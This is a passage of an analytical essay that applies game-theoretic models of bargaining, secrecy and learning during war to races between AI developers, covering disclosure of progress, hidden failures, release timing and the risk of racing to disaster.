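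Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how quickly other developers catch up. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on its capability index. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks, which developers cannot easily prepare for. Both figures compare released models, so if the leading developer uses a closed model internally for three months before releasing it, the open model that matches it arrives seven to thirteen months after that internal use began.

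This lag doesn't show how much leaked, because some developers may have found the same methods independently. How long the leader's advantage lasts matters more to a rival government, and so far that seems to be about a year at most.

### Paying to learn before bargaining

A year is long enough for a leader to negotiate with information that its rival lacks. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models bargaining between two sides, A and B. A can first spend resources to learn how strong it is, and B cannot see whether it has done so. B then makes a single offer, and A must accept it or fight.

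Suppose A's chance of winning could be anything from 35% to 65%, all equally likely, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting is then worth between 0.25 and 0.55 to A, and 0.4 on average. If B is sure that A knows no more than this, B offers 0.4, the least A will accept.

That offer also gives A the strongest reason to learn its own strength. A is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so any news would decide its choice. Half the time, A would learn that fighting is worth more than the offer, by 0.075 on average, so the news is worth 0.0375. If A can learn for less than that, B can no longer assume that A will stay uninformed.

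| What learning costs A | How often A learns | B's offer | Risk of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.017 | Always | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.025 | 93% of the time | 0.43 | 38% |
| Just under 0.0375 | 86% of the time | 0.40 | 43% |
| More than 0.0375 | Never | 0.40 | None |

The risk peaks just before learning becomes too expensive. As the cost rises, A learns less often, which prevents some fights. But A will pay the higher cost only if it expects a worse offer, and in this example the worse offers cause more fights than less learning prevents.

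Learning benefits A at B's expense. When A gives up almost nothing to learn, its average payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.47, while B's falls from 0.6 to 0.47. Their combined payoff falls by 0.07, which is the average loss from the fights.

Learning can also prevent a fight. When A's chance of winning could be anything from 20% to 80%, B would offer only 0.3 if it thought A had learned its own strength. If A had not learned it, A would refuse, since fighting is worth 0.4 on average. If A had learned it, A would accept a third of the time, when it found that it was weak.

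A laboratory usually trains a model to use or sell it, so it learns about its own strength at little additional cost. This case corresponds to the first row of the table, where the risk is one in three instead of zero. A test with no other purpose, such as a government's secret exercise to see how much AI would help in a cyberattack, is more likely to have a moderate cost. The comparison is loose in either case, because training a model makes a laboratory stronger as well as better informed.

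Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, study two states that start with no private information and build up their strength before they bargain. In a large class of models, both have reason to keep each other guessing about how much they have invested, even though this creates a risk of war. If its rival knew its exact strength, a state could expect an offer worth no more to it than fighting. If AI developers are in a similar position, publishing one set of results won't end the uncertainty for long, since each developer will have the same reason to be secretive about its next model.

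### Failures that nobody reports

Developers also have reasons to hide failed experiments. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) analyses a model in which two firms start on a risky project that may be a dead end. Either can switch to a safe but less valuable project, and whoever finishes a project first takes the whole reward. Each firm can see its rival's successes, for instance in patents, but not its failures or what it is working on.

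A firm that discovers a dead end quietly switches to the safe project, while its rival carries on with work that cannot succeed. The firm gains from hiding its discovery as long as the safe project is worth something, because a rival that knew would start competing for that project too.

The rival may also give up on a good idea too early. Suppose both firms think a method has a 60% chance of working, and each needs a year on average to find out. If the method works, there is a 63% chance that the other firm will have announced a success within the year. A firm that has found nothing by then and heard nothing from its rival should put the chance that the method works at about 36%. If the safe project is worth half as much as success with the method, the firm may well switch to it.

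In AI, a developer can hide its successes as well as its failures. If a rival publishes nothing about a method, the method may have failed, or the rival may be using it internally. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of failure than in Akcigit and Liu's model, so laboratories are probably less likely to abandon a good method because of it. But they waste more effort, because they repeat each other's successes as well as each other's failures.

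Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect payments from both firms in advance and reward whichever reports a dead end. The rewards have to be large enough to make prompt reporting worthwhile. An AI laboratory could falsely report a promising method as a failure, so the third party would need to examine the experiments.

### When public knowledge makes a race safer

Sharing results would reduce duplication, but it might also make the race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous technology. Each starts with some research capability and decides how much of it to devote to safety instead of performance. The winner uses the technology, and the less it devoted to safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

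The result depends on decisiveness, the paper's term for how much a small lead in performance matters. Under the paper's formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 2, 65% if it is 6, and 95% if it is 30.

The risk of disaster is lowest, or tied for lowest, when neither state knows even its own capability, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it win. If each knows only its own, a weak state takes more risks to keep up with a rival that may be stronger. If each also knows the other's, states that are far apart in capability compete less, while states that are close together cut back on safety. On balance, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, the two are equally risky when decisiveness is about 6.

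In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 0.1, and a disaster is worth nothing to either side. A leader that knows it is ahead by 0.45 will then accept a 50% chance of disaster, and one ahead by only 0.09 will accept a 90% chance. If it put any more effort into safety, its rival could overtake it.

They find similar behaviour in past races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik publicly revealed that the race was close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. These cases fit the model, but each has other plausible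 explanations, and an increase in missiles does not by itself show that safety fell.

How decisive a lead in AI is depends largely on the speed of takeoff. In a slow takeoff, a small lead does little to determine who wins, so publishing test results would probably make the race safer. In a fast takeoff, two developers who learned they were level could both decide to skip safety work.

### How much secrecy restraint can survive

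In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than full-speed development. There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. If either does, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

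Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast as full-speed development, and that developing faster than safety research carries the same risk of disaster every year.

If both firms race, each gains an extra half-year of development every year than if it kept to the pace of safety. Their profits grow 10 percentage points faster, which is half the difference between 40 and 20. If the annual risk is below 10%, the growth is worth more than the safety, and either firm would break an agreement to hold back.

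A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 20 points of growth. If the annual risk is above 20%, slowing down is worth that loss, so a race between the two can't last. Between 10% and 20%, the firms can end up both racing or both holding back, because each races if it expects the other to race regardless and holds back if it expects the other to do the same.

In general, the boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α is the rate at which development raises a firm's own profits, and β is the rate at which it lowers its rival's. If safety research moved at three quarters of full speed, the boundaries in the example would fall to 5% and 10%, because holding back would slow growth less. If the risk rises as capability moves further ahead of safety, the boundaries apply to the constant risk that would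 make racing equally valuable.

All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag. This lets a firm race in secret. Once the other firm finds out, it can race at the same speed but cannot close the gap. After a one-year lag, the cheating firm is half a year of development ahead, and its profits are about 10% higher than in an equal race.

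Firms hold back because they expect cheating to start a race as soon as it is discovered. If they discount future profits at 30% a year, this threat deters cheating only if discovery would come within a certain time.

| Annual risk of disaster from racing | Longest lag at which both firms hold back |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | They never hold back |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3.1 years |
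| 18% | 7.1 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

If every rate in the example were twice as high, the lags would be half as long. A few months of secrecy would therefore matter most if the danger were barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. The table gives only the longest lag at which restraint is possible, so two firms that can see everything may still race at a 15% risk if each expects the other to.

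This version of the model assumes that only deployed systems make money or cause disasters. But unreleased models can do harm too, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A firm that raced in secret would face such risks before its rival knew about them, which makes cheating less attractive, but it could also use the hidden model to speed up its research and extend its lead. The table could therefore overstate or understate how attractive cheating is.

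### When the leader would disclose

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators track it. They would have to commit early, because a firm that is already secretly ahead has less reason to agree.

A leader that waits until bargaining starts may have little reason to disclose, even if its rival would believe it. In the example with A and B, suppose A proves that fighting is worth 0.5 to it. B then raises its offer to 0.5 and no further, so A gets only what it would have got from fighting. If the proof also revealed part of A's method, A would do better to keep quiet and fight. To get A to disclose, B would have to promise in advance to share some of the 0.2 that a settlement saves.

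Whether a developer discloses its lead also depends on the size of that lead. A developer that is far ahead may want to show it, because a discouraged rival competes less, while one that is barely ahead may prefer to hide how close the race is. If only developers with large leads disclose, rivals can infer from silence that a developer has a small lead or none, but they can't tell which.

Rivals are most likely to believe evidence they can check without access to the model. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is close to ideal, because a program can check every step and the proof probably reveals little about how Anthropic trained the model. But a single success that Anthropic could choose to publicise doesn't show how often the model fails.

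OpenAI's recent disclosure is harder to assess. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's progress in pretraining and called for common limits on AI development. Sam Altman, whose post Freedom Bunker reproduces, said that OpenAI was providing "a lot of transparency" in the hope that the field would agree on such limits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that wants mutual restraint has good reason to disclose its progress. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and a company could use selected figures to persuade its rivals to slow down while it carried on.

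Even an admission that seems to hurt a company may not convince people. Freedom Bunker dismisses the warnings from staff as "FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release also implies that it is very powerful, so sceptics can treat the warning as advertising.

The law could require developers to disclose information they would not choose to share. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The act exempts these summaries from public records requests, and developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish. The European Union's AI Act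 exempts most research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

A confidential summary could help California respond to a dangerous internal model, but a rival would learn nothing from it. The summary would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model only if the state published something about the developer's progress, or if both developers trusted the state to warn each if the other began to race.

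## How war reveals information in models of bargaining while fighting

Rivals who cannot trust each other's disclosures may still learn from fighting. In Fearon's 1995 model they cannot use what they learn, because war is a single lottery and neither side can make another offer once it starts. The model can explain why a war begins, but not why two governments refuse a deal and then sign one months later, while both still have armies in the field. Political scientists have therefore built models in which the two sides keep making offers between battles.

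### War as a series of battles

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) describes a war over a fixed number of objectives, such as forts. One side makes an offer. If the other refuses, they fight a battle for one fort, both suffer losses in the fighting, and the side that refused makes the next offer. The war ends when one side accepts an offer or captures every fort.

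Suppose A wins each battle with probability *p* and holds *k* of the *N* forts. If the sides never settled, A's chance of winning the war would be

(1 − *s*<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *s*<sup>*N*</sup>), where *s* = (1 − *p*)/*p*

With ten forts divided equally, A would win the war 99% of the time if *p* is 0.7 and 12% of the time if *p* is 0.4. So a disagreement about who fights better can become a much larger disagreement about who will win.

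Slantchev finds that if both sides know *p*, they settle before the first battle, for the same reason as in Fearon's model. In most of these models, the two sides fight because at least one of them has something to learn.

### When one side knows more

Suppose B knows how strong it is and A does not. A can offer a share that only a weak B would accept. If B refuses, they fight a battle and A makes a better offer. Economists call this screening. A weak B could also refuse, hoping to pass for a strong one, but it would then have to fight a battle it would probably lose. This risk deters bluffing, so a refusal can persuade A that B is strong when B's word alone would not.

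Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner use this idea in *A Bargaining Model of War and Peace* (2002). An attacker who underestimates a defender offers too little, and the defender fights to show that it doesn't have to concede so much. Battles also use up limited resources, so the balance of strength changes as the attacker learns about it. Filson and Werner solved the model only for two types of defender and at most two battles, then began to extend it in *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007).

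Robert Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) allows many offers between one battle and the next. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, explain that the result depends on what A doesn't know. If A is unsure only how much fighting costs B, the sides can settle before any battle if they can exchange enough offers first. If A is unsure how well B fights, they may need at least one battle. This makes sense because a battle gives evidence of who fights better but little evidence of how much each side minds the losses.

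In both models, only the uninformed side makes offers. Slantchev lets both sides make them, so we can compare what A learns from battles with what it learns from talks. In one of his numerical examples, A would win 75% of battles against a moderately strong B and 15% against a very strong one. A begins with a 10% belief that B is very strong. If A wins the first battle, this falls to 2%, and if A loses, it rises to 27%. After three defeats in a row, it would be only 81%.

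A single refusal can reveal B's type. When A holds six of the ten forts, it could keep 0.32 of the prize by making an offer that either type of B would accept, but it does better on average by demanding 0.35, which only the moderately strong type accepts. If B refuses, A concludes that B is very strong, and the war ends with the next offer.

According to Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting stops being useful once it reveals little new information. The sides can settle if they agree on the odds, even when the outcome is uncertain. If both think that A has a 60% chance of winning, they can divide the prize on that basis. A state might even start a war that it expects to lose, if its opponent overestimates its strength and will make concessions for an early peace. In the model, uncertainty generally helps weak states and hurts strong ones, which have to fight to prove their strength.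 Wars also last longer when the sides are more patient, because they are more willing to wait for a better settlement.

Slantchev (2006) corrected a mistake in the original proof in a note also called *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*. He had claimed that on B's turn to make an offer, a moderately strong B would propose something acceptable to A and a very strong B would not. In the corrected model, if both types are patient, both usually make demands that A is certain to refuse. In the example, a moderately strong B expects 0.56 from such a demand and only 0.26 from an acceptable one. Slantchev says that his conclusions still hold, and A still learns more from a refusal than from a battle. But A learns nothing from B's own proposals, so a government that studied its enemy's peace terms for signs of weakness could be wasting its time.

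The main weakness of talks as a source of information is that B can choose its words to mislead A. Battle results are harder to manipulate, because B can't win simply by choosing to, but luck affects them more. This difference between talks and battles is larger in the model than in a real war, because the model's sides always fight as well as they can. A real commander might hold back reserves or hide a new weapon, and the enemy would then underestimate that commander's side.

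### When both sides see the same evidence

In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) model a different kind of disagreement. The two sides begin with different beliefs about how the war would go, even though neither is hiding anything about its strength, and both then observe the same battles.

| Model | Who is uncertain, and about what | What a battle shows | What an offer shows | When fighting stops |
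|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filson and Werner | The attacker, about the defender's strength | Who fights better, while using up resources | A refusal suggests a strong defender | The defender accepts, or one side can't continue |
| Powell | The side making offers, about its opponent's strength or costs | Who fights better, but not what fighting costs them | A refusal suggests high strength or low costs | The opponent accepts, or one side collapses |
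| Slantchev | One side, about its chance of winning each battle | Who fights better, with much luck involved | A refusal can reveal a lot, a demand often very little | Their expectations are close enough, or one side loses every fort |
| Smith and Stam | Both sides, who disagree about the odds | The same evidence to both | Nothing new about strength | Their estimates are close enough for a deal, or one side wins |

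Battles can bring such estimates together. In one example, A wins each battle with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. A thinks there is an 80% chance that it is strong, and B thinks there is a 30% chance. A defeat is half as likely if A is strong (0.3) as if it is weak (0.6), so each defeat halves the odds that A is strong. A's odds begin at 4 to 1, fall to 1 to 1 after two defeats, and fall to 1 to 4 after four. B's odds begin at 3 to 7 and also halve with each defeat.

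The last two columns again assume ten forts divided equally at the start.

| Defeats for A | A's belief that it is strong | B's belief that A is strong | A's estimate of its chance of winning the war | B's estimate of A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% | 81% | 38% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 48% | 13% |
| 4 | 20% | 3% | 12% | 2% |

The gap between their beliefs about A's strength falls from 50 percentage points to 17, and the gap between their estimates of the war's outcome falls from 43 to 10. If the two sides would together lose 20% of the prize's value by continuing to fight, a bargaining range exists once the second gap is below 20 points. That happens only after A's fourth defeat, when it has one fort left. If A had won its first battles instead, three victories would have been enough to reduce the gap to 15 points and open a bargaining range.

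Each battle multiplies both sides' odds that A is strong by the same number, so A's odds are always 9.3 times B's. The gap between their probabilities closes only because both approach zero or 100%. The sides therefore learn very slowly from an indecisive war. After one victory and one defeat, their beliefs are 78% and 27%, as far apart as at the start. They would learn about as much from ten victories and ten defeats as from two defeats in a row.

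In *The Common Priors Assumption*, Fey and Ramsay (2005) object that this leaves the cause of the war unexplained. If leaders disagree because they have had different educations, advisers or experiences, then on their view the leaders have different private information, and modelers should specify what it is. Fey and Ramsay also show that sides that began with the same beliefs can disagree more after learning the same fact. Suppose there are six equally likely possibilities, and A would win only in the first and second. A's private evidence leaves only the second and sixth, so A puts its chance of winning at one half. B's private evidence leaves the second, fifth and sixth, so B puts A's chance at one third. Both then learn that the sixth is false. A is now certain that it will win, while B puts A's chance at one half.

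Private information can therefore produce much of what Smith and Stam wanted to explain, though according to Fey and Ramsay's argument against mutual optimism, it might not produce the war itself. In *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, Smith and Stam (2006) reply that assuming different starting beliefs is a useful way to study how rational opponents settle their disagreements by fighting.

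This dispute matters in practice because the two kinds of disagreement have different remedies. If B has private information, A can learn from B's refusals, and a trustworthy inspection of B's army could replace a battle. If the sides just started from different beliefs, A learns from a refusal only that B is still optimistic, which A already knew, and B has no private information to disclose.

### Why the sides may fight without serious offers

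All four models assume that an accepted offer ends the war. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) drops this assumption. In its model, a government fights rebels who may be weak or strong, and the government can change the terms of any deal later. Weak rebels then have good reason to reject an early offer, because accepting would reveal their weakness.

Suppose the government and rebels are fighting over revenue of 1 per round. While they fight, the government gets 0.6, the rebels get 0.2, and the rest is wasted. In each round, the government has a 10% chance of crushing weak rebels but can never crush strong ones. Both sides value a payoff one round later at 0.95 times as much. If the rebels revealed that they were weak, the government could cut their share to about 0.07. Weak rebels would therefore want at least 2.3 in the first round, more than twice the entire revenue, to accept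 a deal that strong rebels would refuse. But strong rebels would accept such an offer too, because they would take anything above 0.2 for one round and then go back to war.

No offer can separate weak rebels from strong ones, so the government has to fight to tell them apart. If it begins 80% sure that the rebels are weak, it does best to fight for 13 rounds before making a serious offer, learning something in each round. By then it would have crushed about three quarters of weak groups, so if the rebels are still there, it is only about 50% sure that they are weak. It then offers 0.2 per round, which both types accept. This is consistent with the idea that fighting brings beliefs together, but in this model talks contribute nothing to that convergence.

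Fearon and Jin also ask how long a war can last if the sides can make offers very quickly. If the government is uncertain only about the rebels' costs, the war ends almost at once. The rebels expect the government to improve any offer they refuse, so it soon has to offer what the toughest rebels would accept. If the government is uncertain about the rebels' strength, the war can last for years. The government might be facing rebels it could defeat, so it is in no hurry to offer terms that strong rebels would accept. Even if both sides are bound by any deal they accept, the chance of a settlement is high at first, then falls, and rises again late in the war. If they are not bound, the chance can be zero for a long time.

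*Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (Langlois and Langlois 2011, *British Journal of Political Science*) challenges Slantchev more directly. In its model, both sides can make or accept offers at any moment instead of taking turns. In models with turns, a side that refuses an offer has to wait, and usually fight, before the next one, which gives it a reason to accept now. Without this fixed delay, Langlois and Langlois find that both sides keep to extreme demands until much of the war is over, each hoping that the other will give in. The two sides keep learning but do not use what they learn to narrow their differences.

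Langlois and Langlois's result weakens Slantchev's claim that the principle holds under many different bargaining rules. It does not show that the principle fails in the case he studied, because their model leaves out uncertainty about military capability. The result also contrasts with the quick settlements that Fearon and Jin find when the sides are uncertain only about costs. In these models, how long a war lasts can depend on when the sides are allowed to speak, and no treaty or custom fixes that in a real war.

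Some facts are also hard to learn from battles. In *Slow to Learn*, William Spaniel and Peter Bils study uncertainty about how much of a defeated country the winner would want to conquer. Suppose one possible opponent wants only a border province and another wants the whole country, but their armies are equally strong. They would win battles equally often, so no number of battles would show which one a country was fighting. Its opponent's behaviour in negotiations might, but the more ambitious type has a reason to understate its aims.

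### What the history of wars supports

Most wars between states end in negotiated settlements, as do perhaps a third of civil wars, according to studies that Fearon cites. For wars between states, at least, this fits the idea that fighting teaches opponents enough to make a deal. But a settlement after years of fighting is weak evidence that either side learned anything, because they may settle for other reasons. In *The Armed Peace* (2006), Leventoğlu and Slantchev model two sides that know everything about each other and still fight. As Fearon describes the argument, neither side can trust a deal while a surprise attack would be advantageous, and peace becomes possible once the war has destroyed enough to make such an attack less attractive.

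Changes in what the sides demand are more informative. If the sides learn from battles, their demands should change as the war goes on. Slantchev cites historical studies, including Hein Goemans's work on the First World War, in which governments changed their demands after recent successes or failures. Fearon and Jin conclude from other research, by Fred Iklé, Dan Reiter and Eric Min, that this is unusual. Opponents typically fight for long periods over incompatible aims, which battles affect surprisingly little, and then suddenly start negotiating seriously. The later models fit that pattern better than steady convergence does. But Fearon and Jin set out to explain this pattern with their model, so it is not an independent test of the model.

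The Korean War is hard to explain with a simple account of learning. Truce talks began in July 1951, and the front line moved little after that, but the sides did not sign an armistice until July 1953. Much of the delay came from a dispute over whether to send prisoners home against their will. Each side could learn from two more years of battles how stubborn the other was, but not who was right about the prisoners.

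Data on how long wars last are difficult to interpret because the wars that are easiest to settle tend to end first. Suppose half of all wars have a 50% chance of ending in any month, the other half have a 5% chance, and these chances never change. In the first month, 27.5% of wars end. By the seventh month, nearly all the easily settled wars are over, and only about 6% of the remaining wars end. A researcher might conclude that fighting makes opponents less willing to settle, although no war in the example became harder to end. The same effect could hide learning if wars do become easier to settle as they go on.

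Smith and Stam's model also predicts that if a long war brings two opponents' beliefs closer together, they will be less likely to fight over their next dispute, and any war they do fight will be shorter. Researchers can check this without knowing what leaders privately believed. But exhausted countries with ruined armies might also avoid another war for a while, so the most useful cases would be disputes that arise after both sides have rebuilt.

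## Whether racing to build AI reveals information in the same way

When AI developers train and release systems, their rivals can see at least some of the results. If those results reveal information as battles do in the models of bargaining while fighting, racing might eventually bring the developers' expectations close enough for them to agree on a slower pace.

### Battles and training runs

| In the war models | In an AI race |
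|---|---|
| A battle | A training run or a release |
| The result of the battle | How capable the new model turns out to be |
| The chance of winning the war | The chance of ending up with the most capable systems |
| Losses in the fighting | Money, hurried safety work and the risk of a disaster |
| Refusing an offer | Carrying on when a rival proposes to slow down |
| A peace settlement | An agreement on the pace of development |

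These pairings are only an analogy, since Slantchev, Powell, and Smith and Stam wrote about wars. Economists have argued for some related claims without using the war models. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) studies what a developer can learn from a rival's release. Moscarini and Squintani's *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (2003) analyzes what a firm can infer when its rival stays in a research race or drops out. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines when two firms would stop a race that could destroy them both.

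The analogy works best for released models. A rival can buy access and run its own tests, so a developer cannot pass off a weak model as a strong one for long. Even if the developer trains it on questions that resemble a benchmark, a poor model still can't solve hard new problems. A developer can more easily hide strength by not releasing its best model, much as a commander holds back reserves.

Developers with different starting beliefs could also learn from the same results, without having to believe each other's claims. In the earlier example, A and B put the probability of far-reaching returns to scale at 83% and 33%, and their estimates had to come within 33 percentage points of each other for them to make a deal. Suppose a training run gives an encouraging result that is twice as likely if returns extend far. Their estimates rise to 91% and 50%, and a second such result brings them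 to 95% and 67%, which is close enough for a deal. Discouraging results take longer to bring them together. If such results are half as likely when returns extend far, the first one widens the gap slightly, and A and B need three before they can agree.

### Training runs change who is ahead

In Slantchev's model, a side that wins a battle gains a fort but doesn't fight any better in the next battle. A developer that trains a better AI model, however, can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Choi and colleagues list this feedback among the reasons an early lead in AI may last.

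Evidence about who is stronger therefore goes out of date. In the earlier example of learning from battles, four defeats for A reduced the gap between the two sides' beliefs from 50 percentage points to 17. Suppose instead that after each battle there is a 30% chance that a new technology determines afresh who is strong, and that each side then returns to its original belief. After A's fourth defeat, they would still be 30 points apart. Developers who disagree about which methods will matter next may likewise continue to disagree, however carefully they study each other's current models.

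A result can also make a deal possible on terms that one side would have raced to avoid. In the earlier case, no deal was possible because A put its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B put A's chance at 0.5. If A's new model then succeeds and both sides put A's chance at 0.9, a deal becomes possible, but B can get at most 0.2 of the prize, when it had expected 0.4 from the contest. If B saw this coming, it would have good reason to speed up its own work, or to interfere with A's, before the result arrived. Robert Powell develops this reasoning about preventive war in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

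### Letting a rival go first

Unlike an army, which has to fight a battle to learn from it, a developer can wait to see what happens to a rival's product. In Choi and colleagues' model, two developers each have an AI system that may be unsafe, and two periods in which to sell it. Each can release its system at once, or test it privately and decide in the second period. The test never identifies a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. A release shows everyone whether the system is safe, and the developer can withdraw an unsafe system before the second period. Because developers use similar methods, one system's failure is evidence that the other is unsafe too.

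Suppose there is an 80% chance that both systems are safe and a 20% chance that both are unsafe. In each period, a developer that has the market to itself earns 100 from a safe system and loses 500 from an unsafe one. Two developers that release in the same period share the market and the costs equally. If one releases first and the other follows, the first keeps more than half the market.

| Unsafe systems the test catches | Share the first developer keeps | Both wait | Both release | Release alone | Wait while the rival releases | What they do at first |
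|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 40 | 30 | 44 | 16 | Both release |
| All | 70% | 40 | 30 | 36 | 24 | Both release or both wait |
| All | 60% | 40 | 30 | 28 | 32 | Both wait |
| 85% | 55% | 26 | 30 | 24 | 36 | Both wait |

The middle columns give each developer's expected profit over both periods. With an 80% share, for example, a developer that releases alone expects to lose 20 in the first period (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500) and to earn 64 in the second (0.8 × 80).

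At that share, each developer does better by releasing whatever the other does, so they get 30 each when they could have had 40. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. At 70%, each developer releases only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out. The test already catches every unsafe system in these cases, so developers who race take the risk of an early release and learn only what they could have learned by waiting.

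The opposite problem appears when the test is less reliable and the advantage of going first is small. In the bottom row, the developers would get 30 each by releasing together, because they learn more from early release than from the test. But each would rather let the other take the risk, so both wait and get 26.

In the general model, with imperfect tests and systems that are only partly alike, the outcome depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. At low risk, competition pushes developers to release too early. At higher risk, they release too little, and at still higher risk, nobody releases in the first period, which is also best for their joint profits. A race to the bottom becomes more likely as systems become more alike, because if both are safe, the developers will have to share the market later, which makes an early lead worth more.

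The analysis so far compares the developers' choices with those that would maximise their joint profits, which may not be best for society. Choi and colleagues would correct for this by making developers liable for damage in proportion to their share of the benefits. If customers gain as much from a safe system as the developer earns, the developer would pay for half of any damage. This makes the developers' joint interest match society's, but each may still release early to get ahead of the other.

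The model probably overstates how informative release is. It assumes that one period of sales settles whether a system is safe, but some of the failures that matter most in AI are too rare to appear so quickly. It also assumes that both developers survive a disaster and can then withdraw their products.

### What a rival's persistence shows

Each developer may see whether the other is carrying on, even before either has anything to release. In Moscarini and Squintani's model, two firms pay to pursue the same invention, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm begins with private evidence of how promising the project is. It can see whether its rival is still in the race, but not the rival's evidence, and a firm that drops out cannot return.

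A simplified example shows how a rival's decision to continue can mislead a laboratory. Suppose a training method is equally likely to be promising or not, and two laboratories each run a small private trial. If the method is promising, a trial has a 50% chance of a good result, 30% of a middling one and 20% of a bad one. If it is not, the chances of good and bad results are reversed. Both laboratories get middling results, which leave the odds even. Each then sees the other continue, infers that the other's result was not bad, and raises its estimate that the method is promising to about 62%. If they had shared their results, both would have stayed at 50%.

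In the full model, each firm becomes more pessimistic as time passes without success. When one quits, the other can infer from the timing how good the quitting firm's private evidence was. If the remaining firm's evidence was similar, it quits immediately and wishes it had quit sooner. If their evidence was very different, the more pessimistic firm quits too early and the other continues alone, so research they should have done side by side takes longer.

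In a research race, a rival's optimism suggests that the technology is promising, which is a reason to keep going. In the war models, by contrast, a refusal to settle suggests that the opponent is strong, which gives the other side a reason to offer more. An AI developer that sees a rival order more chips may conclude that returns to scale extend further than it thought, while the rival is drawing the same conclusion from the developer's own behavior. Races could last longer as a result.

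Moscarini and Squintani admit that firms seldom publish what they spend on individual projects, so the assumption that rivals can see each other's efforts is debatable. In AI, outsiders can see a data centre but can't tell whether its owner is using it to train a larger model or to sell access to an old one.

### A contest that could destroy both sides

In most of the war models, someone survives to make peace, although war can ruin both sides. In *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms develop their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and disappears only when both firms have stopped.

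Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition cannot push the technology past a certain level of danger. At that level, a firm would stop even if it thought its rival's technology would never improve again, and it knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same.

That guarantee no longer holds if a firm sees its rival stop only after a delay. Suppose, as in the earlier example of secret racing, that development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%. Firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and disasters occur at an average rate of one every two years. Each firm's future profits would then be worth 3.3 years of its current income if both stopped now, but only 1.7 years in expectation if both raced for ever.

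| Average time before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Value of stopping first | Value if the rival has just stopped and the firm stops on learning of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 years | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 1 year | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 months | 2.9 | 3.3 |

When news takes more than 2.5 years to arrive on average, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing does better by racing too, and both may continue until a disaster occurs. Faster news makes stopping first worthwhile, but stopping second is always better, so each firm waits for the other to stop. Economists call this a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh find that if news is fast enough, the waiting must end, and the firms overshoot the safe stopping point by an amount at most roughly proportional to the delay in news.

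Faster news can also make matters worse if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. If news takes an average of 3.3 years to arrive, they can still agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If the delay falls to two years, waiting becomes safe enough that neither will stop without proof, so both keep racing until disaster. At one year, stopping first becomes worthwhile and endless racing is no longer stable. A slight improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm that a large one would avoid.

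The exact delays mean little because they depend on invented rates, and halving every rate would double them. The assumption that both firms know the risk matters more. It means that they learn nothing about how dangerous the technology is by surviving another year, and that they learn only whether the other firm has stopped. In the war models, the sides gain information as they take losses, but the firms in this model do not.

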